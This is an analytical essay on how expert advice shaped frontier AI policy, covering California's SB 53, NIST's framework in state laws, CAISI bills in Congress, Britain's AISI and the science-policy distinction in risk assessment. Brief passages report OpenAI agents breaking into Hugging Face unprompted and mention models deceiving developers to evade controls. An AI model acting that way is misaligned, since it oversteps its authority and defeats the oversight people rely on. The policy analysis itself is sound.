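When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he complained that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. Rishi Bommasani had also led the 2024 paper calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt major AI laws, and one of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The report's abstract described its approach as "trust but verify" (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025). According to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), the group emphasised transparency, reports of harmful events, and regulatory thresholds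 that adapt over time.

Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "seeks to implement" the group's recommendations, and the legislature praised the report in the law's findings. The bill's supporters had reason to stress this connection because the governor had commissioned the report and would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed it.

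The timing of changes to SB 53 is better evidence that legislators take up what officials define. When Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, it only declared an intent to legislate on safeguards for frontier AI. By the end of February, he had rewritten it to cover whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in early July, about three weeks after the final report.

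But most of those ideas were older. SB 1047 would also have required safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Leading developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and the UK government had recommended them in October 2023. The experts seem to have helped mostly by showing which parts of SB 1047 could be revived. Wiener dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the new state board. He might have dropped them even without the experts, since the governor had already vetoed a bill with all three.

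In July the Assembly committee added several requirements to the bill, some of them expressly to bring it closer to the report. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows which of the added requirements became law.

| Committee's addition, July 2025 | Law signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers set capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeds them | Large developers describe their thresholds and summarise their risk assessments |
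| Outside auditors check each year, from 2030, whether developers follow their own plans | No audits; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Developers disclose whether they could shut a model down | Not among the required disclosures |
| Developers report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat | Kept, for imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
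| The state publishes a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Kept, starting in 2027 |

The surviving requirements mostly depend on information that developers produce about themselves. Legislators removed the requirement for an outsider to check that information, so the law relies more on trust than on verification. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations had opposed the bill unless it was amended, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had opposed it outright.

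### Where California's definition of catastrophic risk came from

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what developers have to assess. The July version covered a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". These numbers probably did not come from the expert group, which set out general principles and did not argue for or against any particular bill. New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act in June with the same two numbers and the same phrase about money and property. California's drafters probably copied the New York bill, or both states' drafters copied a common draft.

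Legislators took much of the list of dangers from SB 1047, which already covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement.

British officials may have contributed to another part of the law. California's legislators refer in their findings to risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, used both categories with the same examples, and AISI provided the report's secretariat. The Assembly committee quoted the report on the dilemma of acting before the evidence is in. The wording could have reached the legislature through the California experts, who knew the international report well. Either way, a classification that AISI helped to produce seems to have entered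 Californian law while Britain still had no frontier AI law. The legislators left out the international report's third category, systemic risks such as job losses.

Legislators changed the definition again before the final vote. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that they lowered the number of people from 100 to 50, which made the law stricter. Their other changes made it narrower.

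The July version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law covers only harm from a single incident. If a model stole $50 million from each of 30 banks over a year, the $1.5 billion total would have qualified as one scheme under the July version. Under the final law, a court might treat the thefts as 30 incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold.

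The July version also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, the risk may fall outside the law, even though British and US officials have spent years measuring how much models help such people. For weapons, the law still counts expert-level help to a human. It is unclear why legislators treated cyberattacks and weapons differently.

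Legislators also narrowed the duty to report incidents. The July wording would have required developers to report a loss of control that damaged property, but the enacted law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. The change mattered within a year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The July wording might well have covered the attack, depending on whether the break-in counted as property damage. The enacted loss-of-control clause would not, since no injuries have been reported. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

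SB 53 doesn't count information that people could already find in a similar form elsewhere. This exclusion probably didn't come from NIST, because SB 1047 contained a similar one in 2024, before NIST put more emphasis on this kind of marginal risk in its second draft of guidance on misuse, in January 2025. SB 53 improves on the usual idea of marginal risk in one respect. It compares a model only with sources other than foundation models, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that an earlier model gave nearly the same one.

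### NIST's framework in state laws

NIST had a firmer mandate than the California experts, because Congress had told it in 2020 to write its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST arranged the framework around four activities: assigning responsibility for AI risks, identifying them in context, measuring them and then managing them. NIST did not say how much risk an organisation should accept.

Several states have referred to NIST's framework in law. Colorado's 2024 act on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, as passed, required companies that use these systems to have a risk management programme, and named the latest version of the framework as one of the standards for judging whether a programme was reasonable. A company that found and fixed its own violation could also use its adherence to the framework as part of its defence. A 2025 Texas act included a similar defence for companies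 that discover a violation through internal review and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Montana required operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to consider the framework in their risk policies.

Legislators used NIST's work here, since they named it, but mainly as a way for companies to show that they had been careful. They defined the harm themselves. In Colorado the harm was algorithmic discrimination, and in Texas it was mostly a list of things that people may not intentionally use AI to do. Legislators with different ideas about what is wrong with AI could refer to the same framework because NIST had left that question largely open.

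The reference to the "latest version" of NIST's framework also lets NIST change the standard in Colorado's act without a vote in Colorado, a power that state legislators may not have thought much about. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A president could therefore change the standard in a state law by instructing NIST to revise its framework.

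California went further in SB 53, which lets its Office of Emergency Services approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if the federal standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the approved document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it violates California law if it fails to meet the document's standards. A NIST guideline that is voluntary everywhere else could therefore become binding on a company that chose to follow it.

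It is harder to show that any of these clauses changed what companies do. Colorado's legislators postponed their act in 2025, before it took effect. Companies already familiar with NIST's framework also had good reason to want it in state laws, because this gave them a defence based on work they might have been doing anyway.

### Congress and CAISI

Congress has considered establishing the American institute in law almost since the Commerce Department created it. In 2024 committees in both houses approved bills to do this, but both bills lapsed at the end of that Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House bill. He also co-led the House's bipartisan AI task force, but its report came out that December, three months after the House committee approved his bill, so he could not have got the idea from it.

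The task force is a complicated case for a study of influence because its 24 members were legislators advised by staff, so when Obernolte acts on its recommendations, he is acting on advice he helped give.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a new version, the AI Security and Innovation Act. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, it would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress gave CAISI about $10 million for 2026. Legislators would still have to provide the money separately each year, because an authorisation only sets out what Congress intends to spend.

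The committee was unanimous partly because its members put off their disagreements. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. On another bill that day, about data centers' energy and water use, a Democrat said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered her amendment.

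The committee's other AI bills included voluntary guidelines, training programmes and a voluntary scheme for tracking flaws in AI systems. These bills had much in common with the "soft" measures that Jacobson and her co-authors found both parties could support in the states.

A bill approved in committee may still not become law, as happened in 2024. Any bill not passed by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse. Even a bill that passes might help mainly by keeping CAISI in existence. A statute would stop a president from abolishing CAISI by order, but it would not ensure that the agency's views prevail. The CFTC, also established by statute, still lost its argument over derivatives in 1998.

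Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have combined a statute for CAISI with safety rules for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. They then moved some of the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

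Crowell & Moring says that Obernolte introduced the bill in June, but Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported its introduction on 23 July, soon after the attack on Hugging Face. The later date seems more likely, because she was reporting on the day. The attack may therefore explain why the sponsors introduced a separate bill when they did, but it can't explain the whole idea, because Roll Call had described the broader draft, including rules on frontier safety, in June.

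In 2024, the task force led by Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu recommended an incremental approach that relied on existing agencies. Both men now support emergency powers over AI models, and Lieu plans to push a bill that would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Events since 2024 are a likelier reason for their support than anything in the task force's report.

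Democrats won both houses in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require audits of AI systems that help build new models, and more incident reporting. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat and will be able to propose a similar bill there. Definitions may sometimes reach another legislature because the legislator who wrote them moves to it.

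Members of Congress often assign new work to NIST even when they get their definitions elsewhere. One bill would have NIST write security standards for AI agents, and Senator Mark Warner wants it to lead a process for testing models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence", which it defines partly by the ability to get into secured systems without permission. Models that AISI tested in 2026 could already do that in simulations, so this criterion alone would not distinguish superintelligence from products already on sale.

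Some House members now want technical advice more directly. In November, more than two dozen members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to consult its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies and then advise Congress. This would probably be quicker than waiting for an official report, but the public would have no way to check who had said what.

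### Britain's missing AI bill

The UK had a larger technical institute than the US and promised a law earlier. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not list a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said he would legislate within a year. He planned to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

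As of December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still relied on AI companies to grant it access voluntarily, and it had moved closer to ministers since Andy Burnham brought it into the Cabinet Office.

By then AISI had defined the abilities it was worried about, built tests for them and published results that other officials used, so a lack of technical work does not explain the delay. A drafter describing which models need testing would have had more material to work from in London than in Sacramento, but the politics were less favourable. According to press reports in 2025, ministers were reluctant to act before the Trump administration and wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, the subject of a bitter dispute between artists and technology companies.

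AISI's success may also have made a law seem less urgent, much as the NIH guidelines did for recombinant DNA. Ministers could point out that British testers already had access to models before release. The interruption of that access in September 2026 made it harder to argue that voluntary agreements were enough, but the government regained at least some access by negotiating.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI regulator and brought it back in 2025, but such bills seldom pass without the government's support. In November 2026, the Commons business committee called for an AI safety and security bill, and MPs used AISI's weak position as an argument for legislation. That is a form of uptake, although it doesn't oblige ministers to act.

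The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the likelier route in the short term, and ministers linked their October promise on incident reporting to it. The bill would extend existing security rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Adding a clause to a bill that is already well advanced is much easier than finding parliamentary time for a new one. But the clause has to fit a bill about protecting essential services, so it might leave out AI developers, as Nuala Polo warned.

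## Whose concerns shape the official definition, and whose are left out?

When California's legislators listed the risks of frontier AI in SB 53, they left out job losses. Some critics blame choices like this on a small network of people who worry about catastrophe and got into government early. Others blame AI companies, which own the models that officials need to study.

### Experts in a period of uncertainty

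Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities" in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members may come from several disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim.

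Such groups gain influence when leaders are uncertain. On a new and technical subject, leaders may not know what they want or who their allies are, as they usually would on a familiar one. They therefore ask specialists what causes the problem, who would gain or lose from each response, and which options would fail. When specialists rule out an option, politicians may never consider it. Haas thought the effect could be greatest when a government is about to regulate something for the first time, because early decisions set a pattern for later ones.

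Leaders may also consult experts for political reasons, such as to gain support for a policy they have already chosen or to have someone share the blame if it fails. Haas noted that experts recruited for these reasons sometimes pursue their own aims anyway.

He distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they respond to contrary evidence. If new facts undermined their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. Several of the biologists who had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA came close to meeting this standard in 1977, when they changed their minds while Congress was still considering a law.

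The people who worry about catastrophic AI only partly fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They share values, causal beliefs and a policy aim, but Haas also required members to agree on a body of knowledge. He classed groups with common aims but disputed knowledge as interest groups or social movements. Researchers still disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, so a critic could reasonably call this network a social movement.

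In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety field as an epistemic community by observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close ties, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, according to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). They also saw a risk that members would come to think alike. A group like this can agree quickly and give ministers a clear answer, but outsiders with different concerns may struggle to be heard.

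The political scientist Mai'a Cross identified conditions that make an epistemic community more persuasive, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied them to AI researchers. For example, experts are more persuasive when the issue is uncertain and prominent, and when they have access to decision-makers, arrive early, and are more united than their rivals. Britain in the summer of 2023 met all of these conditions fairly well.

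That makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at scientists and at single cases, which reveal little about what would have happened without the experts. Haas had asked researchers to trace what a community's members believed and did, identify credible alternatives that their influence closed off, and compare governments where the community was active with governments where it was not. By that standard, a shared funder or a previous job is a reason to investigate, but showing influence requires finding a decision that the community changed.

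### The network in London

Laurie Clarke's 2023 Politico article, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", is the best-known version of the charge against the British government. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, later cited it to support a broader claim that existential risk became the main focus of concern in 2023 and often drew attention away from the material harms that come from companies' control of AI.

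The Taskforce hired from organisations that study catastrophic risk and used ARC Evals as an early testing partner. Several of these organisations had received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could destroy humanity.

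But most of the Taskforce's staff could not have caused Sunak's main decision, to hold the summit, because he announced it in June 2023, before Ian Hogarth had hired them. Sunak also had other reasons to act. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence letter that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

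The letter is not a completely separate explanation, because the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, was one of the organisations the Taskforce later hired from. Haas observed that an epistemic community can itself produce the shock that prompts leaders to seek advice, and this may be an example. But the signatories included eminent scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies, whom Sunak would probably have listened to anyway.

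Sunak may also have wanted a subject on which Britain could lead. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill acknowledged complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and doom-laden focus but gave Sunak credit for attempting global leadership. If that was his motive, he may have picked the subject first and then chosen experts to suit it.

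Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Sunak was urging other countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The governments at the summit accepted similar words in their joint declaration. They also called for work on fairness, bias and privacy, so the British emphasis on catastrophe did not exclude those concerns.

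The network's influence is clearer in the choice of tests, because ARC Evals was testing for autonomous replication before the government made it a priority. Specialists in employment or policing would probably have started with different tests. Haas told researchers to look for alternatives that were shut out in this way, although nobody can verify what a different team would have done in 2023.

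The main defence of the early appointments is that ministers had few other candidates. Most people who had tested frontier models worked for the companies that made them or for non-profits worried about catastrophe. This is a good argument for the technical posts, because an expert on biased hiring software would not necessarily know how to test a model's ability to hack. It is a much weaker argument for letting the same people decide which harms to test for. Britain had plenty of researchers who studied discrimination, surveillance and work, and the Taskforce could have given more of them a say, as it did with the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project.

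### Funded fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

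Many fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The arrangement was legal, since a 1970 act lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government, but many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. They feared the fellows would direct Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

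Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, who has generally wanted fewer restrictions on AI companies, attacked the same funder from the opposite side. He claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had done more than warn people about risk. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Open Philanthropy believed technology had greatly improved human well-being and that AI could do the same, but that AI also posed unprecedented risks. The spokesperson said that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and described the work Open Philanthropy funded as "thoughtful" and "nonpartisan". This is a fair reply to a charge about motives, but it does not address whether the money changed any decisions.

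The senators' decisions do not fit the 2023 accusation well. Blumenthal proposed licensing AI companies, which would have restricted them more than almost any other proposal then before Congress. In May 2024, Schumer and his three colleagues published a plan for AI policy, best known for recommending at least $32 billion a year in spending on non-military AI research. Any effort by the fellows to focus the Senate on catastrophic risks had limited success.

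A fellow's presence in an office is also hard to interpret, because senators who already care about AI are more likely to want one. A researcher could compare the bills of offices that took a fellow with those of similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one, but nobody appears to have done this.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* made a more specific claim, that the RAND Corporation had heavily shaped President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It described RAND, a large research organisation, as increasingly tied to the movement. RAND's role deserves more attention than the fellows do because Biden's order included a mandatory reporting rule and two states later copied its compute threshold. Drafts or correspondence showing that RAND proposed the rule would largely prove the claim for that part of the order. However, the article is openly hostile,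 and it is still unclear who chose the 10²⁶ threshold.

The article also objected to Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the US institute, because he had put the chance of disaster from human-level AI at about 50 percent. That forecast is a good reason to have someone else check his choice of tests, but it does not show that any test was wrong.

Even if the network had little effect on particular laws, it might have crowded out other concerns. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that restricting the research field to future catastrophes would make it less effective at reducing harm, partly because catastrophic and ordinary risks have a lot in common. For example, the same weakness might let an attacker take over a shop's customer-service agent or an agent that manages a power station. The paper also warns that developers could talk about preventing catastrophes while resisting effective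 regulation.

This argument about incentives is reasonable, but it needs evidence that other work suffered. State legislatures offer little such evidence, since they kept working on discrimination and companion chatbots while they debated catastrophic risk. Crowding out is more likely inside a small testing institute, where a specialist who spends a month on cyberattacks cannot spend it on anything else.

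### Companies that own the models

Companies can influence officials without placing anyone in government. Developers decide which unreleased models testers can access, and they know more than anyone else about how people use their models. Officials who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid tests or statements that might upset it. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief scientist, has argued that evaluations for military use must be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships".

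This kind of influence is hard to detect because a test that an official decides not to request leaves no record. AISI has found flaws that developers had to fix, which suggests that it is not simply friendly to them. But ministers have refused to say which companies gave it their latest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI is more lenient with developers that give it more access.

The evidence on lobbying is better. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million lobbying the US government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. That is about 24 times Horizon's starting grant, though the companies were lobbying on every subject that affected them, not only AI.

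We can also compare drafts before and after companies objected. California's legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to opposition, and President Trump put off signing his 2026 AI order after technology figures objected. These episodes are stronger evidence of influence than anything public about the fellows, because an identifiable decision changed after somebody objected. Companies mainly weakened the remedy in these cases, while California kept its list of catastrophic risks.

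Some critics combine the two charges and suggest that companies encourage talk of distant catastrophe to avoid regulation today. To show how quickly support for regulation faded, AI Now cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told Congress that regulation was essential and 15 months later lobbied against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. The dates suggest that AI Now is referring to SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm. If talk of catastrophe protected companies from regulation, OpenAI would have had less reason to oppose a bill based on it. Companies may welcome such talk when it leads to summits and voluntary promises, but not when it leads to legal duties.

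### What the state committees left out

Officials outside the specialist institutes have defined AI's risks very differently. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They scored each report's discussion of AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, giving zero for no mention, one for a brief mention and two for a substantial discussion, so each area could total at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned risks from AI in agriculture.

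The researchers also compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, which classifies more than 700 risks from 65 mostly academic documents. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
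| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

None of the 18 committees mentioned loss of control in this sense (first row), while half discussed systems that work worse for some groups than others. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the catastrophic-risk network took over American AI policy. However, the sample includes California's 2023 report on generative AI and omits its 2025 report on frontier AI, which came before SB 53. Officials seem to define AI's risks differently depending on what their government asks them to study.

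The comparison has some weaknesses. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledged that the repository's documents were bound to mention many risks because they had been selected for classifying risks. They also gave the figure for cyberattacks and weapons as 13 percent in one place and 16 percent in another. Their cutoff for calling a difference notable was lenient. With 24 categories, about five could meet it by chance alone, and the researchers marked five as significant. The smaller gaps therefore deserve little weight, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap between none of 18 reports and almost half of 65 documents.

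The researchers were more troubled that the committees' reports treated the harms they did include as individual instead of systemic. Faced with a biased algorithm, for example, a committee would recommend a risk assessment for the model. This could help if the model were the problem. It would do less if nobody had collected the data needed to improve the model, or if the model were accurately reproducing an unfair system of policing or housing. The individual framing may appeal to officials because an agency can order an assessment this year, whereas reforming housing would take much longer and involve many other departments.

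Companies were well represented on the committees. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. The New Jersey committee warned the state against delaying wider adoption of AI, a conclusion that companies selling AI would also favor. But 11 of the 18 states gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI, so a committee with fewer company representatives might have reached the same conclusion. A researcher with all the membership lists could check whether committees with more industry members paid less attention to risks.

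### Whether public concern reaches Congress

Elected politicians could correct these omissions if they responded to the public's worries. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) looked for this response in about 4.9 million Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 from members of Congress. He sorted the messages by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition, and checked whether public and congressional messages rose together.

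When public messages about AI in general rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large weekly change, congressional messages rose by about 22 percent. The increase was 20 percent for messages about innovation, 13 percent for ethics, which was not statistically significant, and close to zero for competition. Schiff concluded that the public had no special role in drawing Congress's attention to ethics.

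That conclusion is reasonable if it means he found no evidence of a special role. But it would be too strong to say that Congress listened to the public about innovation and ignored it about ethics. A rough calculation from his reported effect sizes and significance levels suggests that chance could easily account for the difference between 20 and 13 percent. The overall effect was also small, at about one and a half extra messages a week from all of Congress. And people who used the hashtag #AI in 2018 were probably more enthusiastic about technology than most voters.

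Over the three years, the share of messages about AI from members of Congress that dealt with ethics rose from almost zero to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Academics, campaigners or journalists may have persuaded the members, and any of these would fit Haas's theory better than a response to public opinion would. Schiff did not test the influence of experts. His ethics category also included safety as well as bias, privacy and inequality, so we cannot tell from his results which of these concerns Congress took up. Messages are also a weak measure of influence, since a member can post about bias often and never vote for a bill on it.

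### Ministers change "safety" to "security"

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and changed how they described the institutes' work.

| Institute | Earlier description | Later description |
|---|---|---|
| UK, renamed February 2025 | Dangerous abilities, effects on society, safeguards, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, loss of control |
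| US, renamed June 2025 | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the threat from foreign AI |

In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) presented the British name change as a clarification. He wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focussed on", and that their work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but did not name any project that would end.

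Kyle was right about most of what the institute had done. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, safeguards and models' ability to act on their own. But when ministers launched the institute in November 2023, they promised that it would examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Staff had already narrowed that scope in practice when Kyle made the change official.

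He kept loss of control within AISI's remit. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he told Parliament that some risks might come from the models themselves, without any malicious user. AISI's later work on unauthorised actions by AI agents therefore fitted both its old and new remits. This suggests that "security" covered more than defence against criminals and hostile states.

The government's best argument for the change is that a small institute does better work when it has a clear task. Testing a model's ability to hack requires different skills from deciding whether it treats job applicants fairly, which also involves political judgements that a laboratory has no special authority to make. Kyle assured Parliament that his department, which Andy Burnham abolished 17 months later, was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition for technical solutions and its work on checking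 AI systems. But those programmes did not give anyone early access to frontier models, so bias researchers lost a possible claim to the government's most valuable testing arrangement.

Khlaaf criticised the change for a different reason. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, such as attackers extracting sensitive data from them. But she feared that superficial tests would make military systems look safe before they were ready. No public evidence shows that AISI's tests have led the armed forces to adopt an unsafe system, but her concern is hard to dismiss because the public would probably not see the results of a test on a military system.

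The American change went further. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it, he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. His department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to look for hidden access and foreign influence in other countries' AI systems. It also asked CAISI to represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. The new description of the mission left out individual rights, which the old institute's had included.

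CAISI kept testing American and foreign models under its new name. The administration's focus on measurable dangers makes it easier to tell whether a small agency is doing its job, and such dangers attract support from both parties. But requiring risks to be demonstrable can exclude a danger until after it has caused harm. In June 2025 nobody could have pointed to a case of AI agents breaking into a company without being told to, but OpenAI's agents did so 13 months later.

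Politics explains these changes more simply than the influence of the catastrophic-risk network or of companies does. Lutnick was carrying out the new president's promise to deregulate AI, and Kyle's department announced the British name three days after the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The catastrophic-risk network is unlikely to have chosen to drop "safety", and in Washington it could not stop a minister from assigning its former colleagues to argue against foreign regulation. Companies had more to gain from the American announcement, but there is no public evidence that they wrote it.

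## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

By the summer of 2025, the British and American governments had told their AI institutes which dangers to study. Neither has told the public how much risk from those dangers it would accept. For now, whenever a company finishes a powerful model, the company itself usually decides how much risk is acceptable.

Regulators were arguing about who should make such decisions long before frontier AI, mostly in connection with chemicals that might cause cancer.

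### The 1983 report on risk assessment

By the early 1980s, critics had challenged US federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and many other substances. Congress asked for a study of how agencies judged these risks, and the National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book.

The Council's committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. In risk assessment, scientists describe as accurately as they can how a substance might affect people's health. In risk management, officials weigh those effects against the other consequences of regulating, which requires value judgements. Nitrites, for example, may raise the risk of cancer, but they protect people from botulism. A toxicologist can estimate both effects but has no special authority to say how much of one risk people should accept to avoid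 the other.

In the chapter *Recommendations*, the committee gave a practical reason for keeping the two apart. If people see that economic or political concerns have influenced the science, they stop trusting the assessment, and the decision based on it may lose legitimacy. Even a suspicion of influence can do this. William Ruckelshaus returned to run the EPA in 1983, after its previous leaders had damaged trust in its science. He took the stricter view that assessment should rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", according to Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991).

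The committee did not think this was fully possible, because the data are incomplete. If a chemical gives rats cancer at high doses, an assessor still has to assume how it affects people who swallow tiny amounts, and a cautious assumption can produce a far higher risk estimate than an optimistic one. The committee wanted agencies to choose such assumptions in advance and apply them consistently. It also wanted them to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, show which parts rested on science and which on policy, and let independent scientists review it. It wanted the same done for important decisions not to regulate.

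However, the committee did not ask agencies to put their scientists and policymakers in separate organisations. It had reviewed agencies' arrangements and found no clear evidence that separation kept politics out of the science. Complete separation could also prevent decision-makers from learning how uncertain an estimate was. The distinction itself lasted, and the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still used it to describe federal practice.

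### Jasanoff's objection and Pielke's advice

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, questioned the distinction between science and policy in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advised the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration. She argued that advisers and officials negotiate the boundary rather than discover it, and that the result determines who has authority. Politicians are expected to leave a question alone if everyone agrees that it is scientific, but an agency that can describe the same question as policy can overrule the scientists.

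In Jasanoff's cases, scientific advice tended to work best politically when advisers and officials had some room to negotiate the boundary between science and policy. This makes the 1983 committee's written assessments more useful, because outsiders can see where the negotiators put that boundary and argue for moving it.

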